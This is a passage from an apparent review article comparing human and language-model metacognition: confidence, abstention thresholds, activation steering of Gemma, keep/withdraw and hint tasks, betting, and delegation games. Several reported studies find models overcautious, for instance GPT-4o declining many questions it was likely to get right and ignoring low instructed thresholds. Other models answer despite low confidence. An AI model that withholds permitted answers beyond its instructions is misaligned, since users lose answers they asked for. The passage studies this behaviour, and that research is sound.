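The older explanation attributes the effect to monitoring. People notice that an answer took a long time, infer that the problem is hard, and become less sure. The rising ratings count against a simple version of this explanation, because more time on a puzzle went with more confidence in the current answer. Low final confidence doesn't show that a student made a bad decision. If a wrong answer has no penalty, it is worth giving an answer with even a 33% chance of being right.

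Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, added a penalty for wrong answers and also examined the answers people withheld. People solved four-option analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to…", and rated their confidence in each answer before deciding whether to submit it. In most groups, they gained two points for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and could withhold an answer without losing points. Confidence in submitted answers again fell as thinking time increased (average correlations between −0.29 and −0.46), while confidence in withheld answers stayed about the same.

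Ackerman concludes that people give up on a problem when their confidence is below a fixed level, which is separate from their criterion for submitting an answer. When their confidence is between the two, they keep thinking. The criterion for submitting falls as they spend more time on the problem, so they eventually submit some answers they would have held back earlier. They still decline the answers they trust least, so the gamma correlation between confidence and the decision to submit remained high, at 0.85 to 0.94.

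The criterion does not always fall, either. Ackerman reanalysed answers to general-knowledge questions and found that confidence in submitted answers hardly changed with the time spent on a question. Her model may therefore apply better to people settling for a doubtful solution to a puzzle than to people guessing at a fact.

One group of 63 people in the analogy experiments answered questions even though they had nothing to gain by it. They started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for each wrong answer they submitted. Right answers earned nothing, so anyone who declined every question would keep the whole bonus, but only one person did so. On average, the group declined 23% of the questions, compared with 12% in a group with ordinary payoffs. They were 81% confident on average in the answers they submitted, so by their own estimates they lost an average of about three quarters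 of a penny on each one.

This was bad control only if money was all they cared about. Ackerman suggests that they may also have wanted to do well, or to protect their reputation on the website that recruited them. Their behaviour is still strong evidence that healthy people want to answer questions even when they could expect to earn more by not answering.

### Asking for help, and people who rarely give up

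People can also act on doubt by asking for help, but their confidence predicts this less well than it predicts withholding an answer. *Metacognitive control processes in question answering* (Undorf, Livneh and Ackerman, 2021) compared the two. In the experiment that Ackerman's reanalysis used, 212 people answered 33 general-knowledge questions and gained or lost two pence for each answer they submitted. One group could say "I don't know" at no cost. Another could pay a penny to see the answer of a successful earlier participant and then try again. A third group had both options, and a fourth had to submit every answer.

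People said "I don't know" to 41% of the questions when that was the only alternative to answering, but asked for help with only 17% when asking for help was the only alternative. The gamma correlation between confidence and the decision whether to answer was 0.89 when people could say "I don't know" and 0.70 when they could ask for help. A correlation of 0.70 is low for healthy adults and resembles the weak link between confidence and decisions that researchers have looked for in patients.

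The payoffs offer a more ordinary explanation. A person whose answer has probability *p* of being right earns 4*p* − 2 pence on average by submitting it. If help would raise that probability to *q*, she earns 4*q* − 3 pence on average by asking for help and then answering. Help is worth paying for only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points. A person who is unsure but expects a poor hint should not ask. Her decision depends on both her confidence and what she thinks of the helper, so a lower correlation does not prove poor control. Some people may also dislike asking for help because it makes them look less capable.

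Some people decline to answer more readily than others. Law, Stankov and Kleitman (2022), in *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering*, gave 176 people, mostly psychology students, three perceptual tests on which they could decline to answer. On one test, they judged whether a box contained few or many dots, and a wrong answer triggered an eight-second buzz. Those who declined often on one test tended to do so on the others. This tendency was distinct from general confidence and cognitive ability, but people who declined more often tended to have higher ability and better grades.

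Ackerman found the opposite, that people who declined more often got fewer answers right. Both results can be true. Ackerman measured declining and success on the same questions, and people who know less about those questions have more reason to decline. Law and colleagues measured ability mainly on other tests, where this effect is weaker. They also measured confidence on tests that didn't let people decline, so their results can't show whether somebody who rarely declines ignores her doubts, has few doubts or is willing to take risks.

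### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no right answer, so the only sensible response is to decline or object. In 1980, Hughes and Grieve asked children aged five and seven questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?", and nearly all of them gave an answer. Waterman, Blades and Spencer showed in 2000 that children usually answered nonsensical questions that called for a yes or no, but usually said they did not know or understand when the question was open, such as what feet have for breakfast.

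The difference suggests that children can often recognise nonsense but still answer when the question is yes-or-no. But "no" is ambiguous, because a child who says that milk is not bigger than water may be rejecting the comparison, which would show good monitoring and good control. Monitoring without control would be clearest if a child answered "yes" and, when asked separately, said that the question makes no sense.

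Adults do something similar in surveys. In 1980, Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of their interviewees gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it. Many of those who gave an opinion without being asked this first therefore probably knew they had none. This evidence is indirect because it compares different people. Some respondents may also have guessed from the name what the law did and sincerely supported or opposed that.

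Child witnesses have a similar problem. Goldsmith and Koriat review studies in which children were reluctant to say "don't know", even about events that had never happened. Mulder and Vrij told children aged four to ten that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer, and the children then gave fewer wrong answers to questions about such events. The instruction contained no information about the events, so at least some of the children had probably been unsure all along. It may also have changed their monitoring, by making them suspect a trick and think harder. The instruction does not always work. In other studies, children gave more wrong answers than adults even after a reminder that they could say "don't know".

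### Whether the same causes could act on a language model

Each of these causes could have a counterpart in language models, though these comparisons are hypotheses. People who rate a model's responses during post-training may prefer an exact date to a decade, much as a listener does. The model could then learn to give exact dates that its own probabilities do not support. A tester could check this by asking the same question many times. If a model answers "1937" 30% of the time and some other year in the 1930s another 60% of the time, then by its own probabilities "the 1930s" is much more likely to be correct. If it still names a single year when the instructions allow any level of precision and penalise errors, it behaves like Ackerman and Goldsmith's students.

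The form of a question could also affect whether a model answers it, because most yes-or-no questions in its training text are answered "yes" or "no". A tester could put the same nonsensical question to the model as a yes-or-no question and as an open one, and ask in a separate run whether the question has an answer. A model that calls the question meaningless in one run and answers "yes" in another would resemble the child who does both. The tester would still have to show, for example from the model's internal activations, that the sign of a problem was present when the model answered.

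The effect of time already spent on a problem is the least direct comparison between people and models. A model does not get bored or regret wasted effort, but it predicts each next word partly from its own earlier reasoning. If long reasoning in its training examples nearly always ended in an answer, the model could be less likely to abstain after a long attempt, whatever its confidence. Hard problems also take longer, so a tester would need to compare short and long attempts that ended with equal confidence. Fewer abstentions after the long attempts would be consistent with a model that requires less confidence to answer as time passes.

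## Evidence that confidence drives abstention in language models

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether language models abstain in the two steps that Koriat and Goldsmith describe in people. They call forming confidence Stage 1, which corresponds to monitoring, and comparing that confidence with a threshold Stage 2, which corresponds to control. A correlation between confidence and abstention could have some other cause, so they also tried to change each stage separately to see whether abstention changed.

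### The four phases

The test had 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, each with one right option and three wrong ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B were instructed to answer with a single digit and no explanation.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of four options. Kumaran and colleagues measured output-probability confidence in the chosen option and, in a separate run, verbal confidence. In Phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option, for abstaining. The researchers falsely warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, and advised them to play safe. Phase 3 used the same instructions, but only with Gemma, while the researchers altered its internal activations to raise or lower its confidence. In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold, which ranged from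 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Otherwise, the models were to reply "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

The first two phases resemble Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment. Both studies measure confidence on a test without the option to abstain, so the option can't have influenced it. But the students hardly changed their answers between the two tests, while GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice remained the most probable of the four options in only 82% of the Phase 2 questions.

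### A threshold with a soft edge

Instead of a strict criterion, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a softer rule, called a logistic regression, in which the probability of abstaining falls gradually as confidence rises:

*P*(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((*C* − *T*) / *τ*)).

Here *C* is the model's confidence from Phase 1, and *T* is the *implicit threshold*, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The *policy temperature*, *τ*, sets how gradually abstention changes with confidence, and a value near zero gives the strict criterion. The regression estimates an intercept, *β*₀, and a slope for confidence, *β*₁, so the threshold is −*β*₀/*β*₁ and the policy temperature is 1/|*β*₁|.

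Kumaran and colleagues report an implicit threshold of about 77% and a policy temperature of about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o. With these values, the rule gives the following probabilities.

| Confidence | Probability of abstaining |
|---|---|
| 37% | 88% |
| 57% | 73% |
| 77% | 50% |
| 97% | 27% |

So the rule predicts that GPT-4o will decline more than a quarter of the questions on which it is nearly certain. The researchers had it give its most probable reply each time, so it should make much the same decision whenever it sees the same question, rather than choosing at random. The gradual slope means that something other than the measured confidence also affects the decision, or that confidence in Phase 1 is an imperfect measure of confidence in Phase 2.

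The 77% threshold is uncertain because the estimate depends on which predictors the rule includes. For the rule with confidence alone, Kumaran and colleagues report an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which put the threshold at 56%. A larger rule that adds question difficulty and other predictors gives about 77% when those predictors have average values. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in Phase 1, and its rescaled confidence was well calibrated, so its average confidence was probably close to 64%. Since it abstained on more than half of the questions, the threshold is probably somewhat above 64%, between the two estimates.

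Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording did, or how closely Wikipedia text matched it. With all of these predictors in the rule, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of the others. But confidence alone had a pseudo-*R*² of only .106, meaning that the rule's log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, was 10.6% better than that of a rule that predicts the same abstention rate for every question. Adding the other predictors raised the pseudo-*R*² to .139, so the rule still lacked most of what determined GPT-4o's decisions.

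### How well the models chose what to withhold

The table shows the results of the first two phases. The estimates for withheld answers assume that the option to abstain did not change the models' answers.

| Model | Right answers, Phase 1 | Abstained, Phase 2 | Right among answers given | Right among answers withheld (estimate) | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% | 77% |
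| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 38% |

Kumaran and colleagues report that Qwen was right on 73.1% of the questions it answered and Gemma on 60.5%. The accuracies in the table differ because they are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers reported in the same paper.

All four models gave answers that were more likely to be right than the ones they withheld, but only by 7 to 13 percentage points. On the multiple-choice test with an even penalty, Koriat and Goldsmith's students withheld about 44% of their answers and gained about 20 points in accuracy. GPT-4o started from almost the same accuracy and withheld more, but gained only about five points.

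A small gain can come from poor monitoring or from poor control. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746 on these questions. (Kumaran and colleagues also report 0.90, apparently for the separate questions they used to rescale its probabilities.) Assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width, as in Higham's method, about 82% of GPT-4o's answers would have been right if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident. If it had chosen the same number of questions at random, 63.7% would have been right. The actual figure was 69.1%, much closer to the result for random choice.

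By this estimate, GPT-4o's monitoring was good enough for a much larger gain, but its control failed to achieve most of it. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o's preferences among the options sometimes changed between phases, so confidence measured in Phase 1 may have been a poorer guide to the answers it would have given in Phase 2.

The link between confidence and abstention can also be compared with the same link in people. Gemma's output-probability confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.68. When no two confidence values are equal, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one, which gives 0.36, compared with an average of 0.93 for the students on the multiple-choice test. These gammas don't measure quite the same thing, because the students deliberately rated their answers, while the researchers read Gemma's confidence from its probabilities. The students also knew the penalty for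 an error, but nobody told the models of any penalty, so there is no correct threshold against which to judge GPT-4o's 77%.

The warning that some questions had no correct option also makes abstention harder to interpret, because a model might choose "5" to mean "none of these" instead of "I'm not sure". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, later tested four models with and without such a warning. Without it, the models abstained less, but they still abstained more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right. The warning therefore can't be the only reason that abstention is related to errors.

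### Changing confidence inside Gemma

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activations. They recorded Gemma's activations at the end of the Phase 2 prompt, just before it replied. From the questions Gemma answered correctly, they chose 25 on which its best option was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the two probabilities were close. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get the steering vector. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

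They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28%. Averaged over 11 of the middle layers, the abstention rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and fell to 7.0% with the strongest addition. The changes were at most about 6% of the normal size of the activations, whereas Ferrando and colleagues' changes were about twice the normal size of the activations. This makes it more likely that the result reflects how Gemma ordinarily works.

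Steering could have changed abstention by changing Gemma's confidence or its threshold for abstaining. To separate the two, Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through particular intermediate variables. One variable was how far probability moved from the abstain option to the best real option. The other, which represented a change of policy, was how much Gemma's likelihood of abstaining changed at the same level of confidence.

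Each unit of steering raised the first variable by about 0.11, and each unit increase in that variable lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product of the unrounded values is −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The same calculation for the change of policy gives −0.22, or 26%. A further −0.32 passed through neither variable. The three effects add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds don't combine by addition, so the percentages can't be read as shares that sum to 100%.

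The conclusion that steering worked mainly through confidence depends on what the first variable measures, and that variable is very close to the decision to abstain. Gemma abstains whenever the abstain option is more probable than every real option, and the variable tracks changes in the difference between those probabilities. It would probably have accounted for most of the effect even if steering had only made Gemma more inclined to abstain in general.

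Kumaran and colleagues recognised a similar problem in Phase 4. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with the abstain option present, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, and the threshold in the instructions added little. They concluded that this confidence was a result of the decision, so they used confidence from Phase 1 instead. But the mediation analysis still relies on probabilities measured with the abstain option present. The steering vector has the same weakness, because the researchers chose its 50 questions partly by how likely the model was to abstain.

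Other experiments show that a general inclination to abstain is a plausible alternative to confidence as the explanation. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026) made separate steering vectors for three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. Steering with each vector also affected abstention for the other reasons, so the vectors seem to share a component. A conflict with human values has little to do with doubt about a fact, so the shared component is probably not confidence in an answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that steering a single layer changed abstention in three families of models that process images. In a Gemma model, steering raised abstention on control questions from 24% to 57%. These results confirm that steering can control abstention but don't establish that it works by changing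 confidence.

A later experiment avoids part of the problem. Kumaran made two steering vectors for Gemma 4 31B from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining. One was the difference between activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and the other was the same difference for output-probability confidence. Kumaran removed from each vector the part it shared with the other, then steered Gemma 4 with what remained as it decided whether to stand by its answers. Both vectors still changed how often it abstained. Lowering verbal confidence clearly increased abstention, while raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions.

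There was no abstain option, so these vectors cannot contain its probability. This makes them better evidence that something related to confidence causes abstention, though it may not be an estimate of whether the answer is right.

### Thresholds set by instruction

Phase 4 tested Stage 2. If a model compares its confidence with a threshold, instructions that change the threshold should change how often it abstains but not its confidence. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence from Phase 1 had about equally strong effects on abstention. Together they gave a pseudo-*R*² of .241, compared with .105 for the threshold alone. Raising the threshold by ten points made the answers GPT-4o gave only about one percentage point more accurate.

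Kumaran and colleagues summarise how each model used the threshold with two numbers, the *shift* and the *scale*. For a given confidence *C*, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold in the instructions is

shift + scale × *C*.

A model that followed the instructions exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so its break-even threshold would equal its confidence. It would also have a policy temperature near zero.

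| Model | Shift | Scale | Policy temperature | Break-even threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 29.3 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 16.6 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 39.3 | 76% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was instructed to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it declined half of the questions on which it was 80% confident. At 50% confidence, its break-even threshold is below zero, so it was more likely to abstain than to answer whatever threshold it was given. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that it abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%.

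DeepSeek seems to have followed the instructions almost perfectly, but the last column leaves out the effect of difficulty, so it applies only to questions so hard that GPT-4o got them wrong in all 20 attempts. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's break-even threshold at 80% confidence rises to about 96%, so it would often answer when instructed to abstain. Gemma's rises to about 62%.

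Gemma's abstention rate at first barely changed with the threshold. With the wording that Kumaran and colleagues used for the other models, it stayed below 5% until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they chose the paraphrase with which Gemma abstained on every question at that threshold.

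The table therefore shows that Gemma can follow a threshold under favourable wording, not that it usually does. With the first wording, Gemma showed something close to monitoring without control. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted its Phase 2 abstentions, so it had a usable signal, but the instruction to use that signal had almost no effect.

Moon found that smaller models ignore thresholds more generally. In the main tests, 12 versions of four openly available models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), answered short factual questions without answer options. The instructions followed a scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and abstaining earns a fraction of a point equal to the threshold. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance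 of being right is above the threshold.

At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With this line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, but the models were already abstaining on 93% of the questions at the lower threshold, so there was little room for an increase. Without the line, the same change in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, even though there was plenty of room for it to rise.

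Moon also tested whether the models could apply a threshold without having to judge their own confidence. The prompt gave a model one of its answers, the probability that the answer was right, and the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, partly followed the rule, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

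Moon's results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who tested larger models and told them to rate their confidence silently before deciding. But Moon's results make it unlikely that language models in general compare their confidence with whatever threshold they are given. Moon also cites *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, in which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty for errors increased.

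Because one extra line in the prompt had such a strong effect, the implicit threshold of 77% from Phase 2 describes GPT-4o with one particular prompt, and another wording could give a very different number.

### Why verbal confidence predicts abstention

Verbal confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right in the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for output-probability confidence. Yet adding it to a rule that already included output-probability confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, raising the pseudo-*R*² by .035 to .064 in Phase 2. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated, at 0.32 to 0.43.

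Confidence can predict whether a person or model will answer a question without accurately indicating whether the answer is right, as long as the decision to answer depends on confidence or on something confidence reflects. For example, students' confidence predicted whether they answered Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, even though it was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Similarly, suppose a model abstains less often when its answer sounds familiar, and also expresses more verbal confidence in such answers. Its verbal confidence will then help to predict abstention, even if familiarity is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

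A simpler explanation is that verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is low. Verbal confidence would then predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, because it determines the decision directly. Kumaran tested this with four models on two sets of questions. The models answered, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show their answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then removed from verbal confidence everything that output-probability confidence could predict. If only noise were left, the remainder should have predicted neither correctness nor abstention.

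| What remained after removing the overlap | AUROC for correctness (median) | AUROC for abstention (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Output-probability confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of verbal confidence predicted abstention but not correctness, while the remainder of output-probability confidence predicted both. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining, support this: they predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66.

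Part of the link could come from the test format. Both the verbal confidence prompt and the later decision prompt showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to evaluate that answer, so a quirk in how the model responds to such prompts would affect both results. The format can't explain the original result, because the models in Phase 2 did not see their earlier answers.

Gemma 3's activations also contained information about abstention that neither measure of confidence captured. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activations in Phase 1, just before the model answered, and found that they predicted abstention in Phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77 after both measures were accounted for. Question difficulty, topic and wording explained little of this, and it is unknown what the extra information represents. It could be a better form of the model's confidence, in which case control is stronger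 than estimated, or a readiness to abstain that is unrelated to doubt. It did not seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because the part of the activations that predicted correctness did not improve the prediction of abstention once both measures of confidence were included.

### Other tasks, and the model left out

The results from all four phases come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning. Kumaran extended the work to four models that reason at length before answering, using four question sets, one of which had no answer options. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. Verbal confidence again predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of the 16. These results are correlational, because the steering experiments used only Gemma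 models that were not reasoning.

The closest match between confidence and abstention comes from a visual task. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, had Qwen 2.5 7B judge differences in contrast and told it to withhold any answer it estimated was less than 60% likely to be right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers. Accuracy was 92.2% across all answers and 99.95% on those it gave. Its decisions matched a simple confidence cut-off in 91.6% of cases, compared with about 78% expected for two unrelated policies that each withheld the same share of answers.

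But 91.2% of the answers the model withheld were right, so it should have given far more of them. It was good at choosing which answers to give, though its criterion for answering was much too high for the instruction it received.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. About 40 abstentions are too few to estimate the logistic rule reliably. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model analyzed therefore covers only models that abstain fairly often, and a model that almost always answers is the most likely to answer despite low confidence.

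Llama's confidence in Phase 1 could have shown whether it had a useful signal. If it had one, 40 abstentions on the questions with the lowest confidence would point to a very low criterion, while 40 abstentions scattered across all levels of confidence would point to a signal that barely affected its decisions.

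## Models that detect their errors and still answer

Kumaran and colleagues left out the model most likely to answer despite low confidence, Llama 3.1 70B, because it hardly ever abstained. Other researchers look for such models by comparing how well a model assesses its own answers with how well it chooses in a task where it can decline or get help. Several have reported models that do well on the first and badly on the second, but most of these reports have another possible explanation.

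### Keeping and withdrawing answers

Cacioli divided 452 of the battery's 524 questions among five tasks. The models had to learn the rules of an invented world, judge whether claims were true, work out what people believed or meant, interpret ambiguous passages, and compare numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, a model had to say "keep" or "withdraw", and then whether it would bet on being right. The main score, called the withdrawal difference, is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores zero.

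| Profile | Cacioli's definition | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Think |
| Withdraws everything | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Withdraws selectively | Withdrawal difference of at least 15 points | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.4), Claude Haiku 4.5 (31.6) and GPT-5.4 (27.9) |

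The other six models fell in between. The boundaries are conventions, and moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. Twelve models changed profile from task to task. GLM-5, for example, had a withdrawal difference of zero when judging claims but 59 points when working out what people meant. Each model received each question only once, so some of these changes may be noise.

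Accurate models give few wrong answers, so their scores can depend on very few questions. Sonnet's highest withdrawal difference was 93.0 points, on the number task, but it got 86 of the 88 questions right, so this score depends on just two wrong answers. It must have withdrawn both, along with six of its right answers. Sonnet's overall difference of 39.4 points is an average over the five tasks. Without the number task it would be 26 points, which means that Sonnet still withdrew wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, on average.

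Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, got about 345 of 362 questions right on the four tasks that Cacioli scored for plain accuracy. If it could not tell which 17 answers were wrong, its best policy was to keep everything unless the penalty for keeping a wrong answer was at least about 20 times the reward for keeping a right one. Cacioli's sample questions mention no such rewards or penalties, so there is no correct criterion for judging the five models that kept everything.

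The selective models also missed one kind of error. The task about the invented world included six questions designed to trap models that rely on superficial similarity. Seventeen of the 20 models, including Sonnet and GPT-5.4, got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on every one of those answers. Two of the three models that got any right were Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept everything. The trap questions resemble Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, on which students confidently gave wrong answers. The models' results on them are better evidence of failed monitoring than of failed control.

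### The hints that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not take

Cacioli's clearest example of monitoring without control comes from comparing Sonnet's withdrawals with its choices in the sixth task. Before each of 72 questions, a model chose to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each answered 98.6% directly, while Haiku answered 84.7% directly and took a hint on 13.9%. Cacioli therefore counts Haiku as the only one of the best monitors that also regulated its choices.

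Sonnet averaged 0.91 points per question, so a hint would probably have improved its score on only a few questions. The sample questions include one on the chemical formula of water.

A withdrawal difference of 40 points would not have been enough to make hints worthwhile. Suppose a model can answer 66 of the 72 questions correctly without help. Before answering, it doubts 45% of the six it would get wrong and 5% of the 66 it would get right. If it takes a hint whenever it has a doubt, it takes an average of 2.7 useful hints and 3.3 needless ones. Each useful hint gains half a point, assuming it leads to the right answer, and each needless one loses half a point. On average, the model scores 0.3 points lower than if it had ignored its doubts.

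The two tasks also measure judgments made at different times. Sonnet withdrew answers after giving them, when it could check them, but chose whether to take a hint before it had an answer. A model might recognise an error when it rereads its answer, even if it could not have predicted the error.

Across all 20 models, Cacioli also found a correlation of 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57) between the withdrawal difference in one task and the rate of answering directly in the other. Cacioli acknowledges that a study of 20 models has only a 62% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even a precise estimate would settle little, because an accurate model should answer directly more often than an inaccurate one, so the rate does not measure how well a model chooses. A better measure would be whether a model takes hints on the questions it gets wrong when it has to answer without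 them.

### Bets

A model's bets may not show whether confidence affects its behaviour, because the choice can reflect something as trivial as the label on an option. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests. In one test, the models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each judgment. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, 29 of them the low one. Gemma 3 27B always bet low, although it was right 86.7% of the time.

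Hou and colleagues then repeated the test with 51 of the models, labeling the bets A and B and swapping which letter meant the larger one. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, and only seven reliably changed letters when the amounts were swapped. The constant bets therefore mostly reflected a preference for a label. Cacioli's models always chose between the same words, so a similar preference could explain why some kept nearly all their answers and DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all of its own. Cacioli acknowledges that the question may partly measure response style.

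Always betting the same amount can also be sensible. With even stakes, the larger bet is better whenever the chance of being right is above a half. With only two options, a model's preferred answer should nearly always meet that condition. So the eight models that always bet high may have bet correctly, and only the 29 that always bet low would have done worse as a result.

On another test, a set of two-choice general-knowledge questions in French, the models' verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. Their output probabilities gave a much more useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.763 for the 41 models with enough usable data. But the models made their bets during the grammar test, so these results don't show that a model bet badly on questions where its own probabilities could have guided it.

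Petrova, Burden and Wynne tested 12 models and 460 people on *MetaLoop*, a set of seven tasks that includes calibration and wagering. They work at Prolific, which sells access to human participants and so has a commercial interest in comparisons between people and models. They report that most models produced usable confidence but failed to act on it suitably, and that only one combined good calibration with rational wagering. People also had a gap between monitoring and control, but of a different kind. They were loss-averse, giving more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain, whereas the models were overconfident.

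Loss aversion is a clear case of a shifted criterion. A person who correctly thinks she has a 60% chance of being right but refuses an even bet is demanding too much certainty. Loss aversion is also consistent with the behavior of Arnold and colleagues' students, who were too cautious and marked too many answers as guesses.

Overconfidence is harder to count as a failure of control. Ben, the imaginary student who was at least 85% sure of every answer, would accept an even bet on all ten and lose four. Each bet would be consistent with his confidence, so the fault would be in his calibration. To establish that models fail to act on usable confidence, Petrova and colleagues would need to show that a model's bet sizes barely depend on its stated confidence in the same answers.

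### Answering or passing the question to a teammate

Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided confidence ratings. He took this approach from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can skip a difficult trial. (Rakefet Ackerman, who ran the word-puzzle experiments, is a different researcher.)

In his Delegate Game, a model first answered a set of questions alone. These were graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Later the model saw which of 50 other questions a simulated teammate had got right. It then had to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them.

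The best rule is to delegate whenever the teammate is more likely to be right. If the person with ten calibrated candidate answers, with confidence from 0.05 to 0.95, has a teammate who is right 60% of the time, she expects five right answers by answering everything herself and six by delegating everything. If she uses her confidence to delegate only the six questions on which it is below 0.60, she expects 6.8, which is 0.8 more than by delegating everything.

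Ackerman measured confidence in the earlier test, before delegation was an option. For models whose output probabilities were available, he used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options and low when it is concentrated on one. He then correlated entropy with the choice to delegate, controlling for features such as the question's topic, its length and how many people would know the answer. The correlation was statistically significant for most of these models and reached almost 0.5 for the best. When he used past correctness instead of entropy, no correlation among the 17 models was higher than 0.3. Newer models tended to do better.

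Confidence affected the models' choices, but not enough to help much. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than both always answering and always delegating. It gained 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases, the team did clearly worse than it would have with the better of those two strategies.

Part of the reason was a bias towards answering. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had got every question right on the record they were shown. A model doesn't need a sense of its own uncertainty to delegate in that case, because it can't do better than a perfect teammate. If it still answers, it has either misjudged the teammate or set its criterion for answering too low. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, so they made some use of the record. The OpenAI models were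 the most consistently biased, with only one exception across four models and several versions of the game. Ackerman suspects that post-training is responsible.

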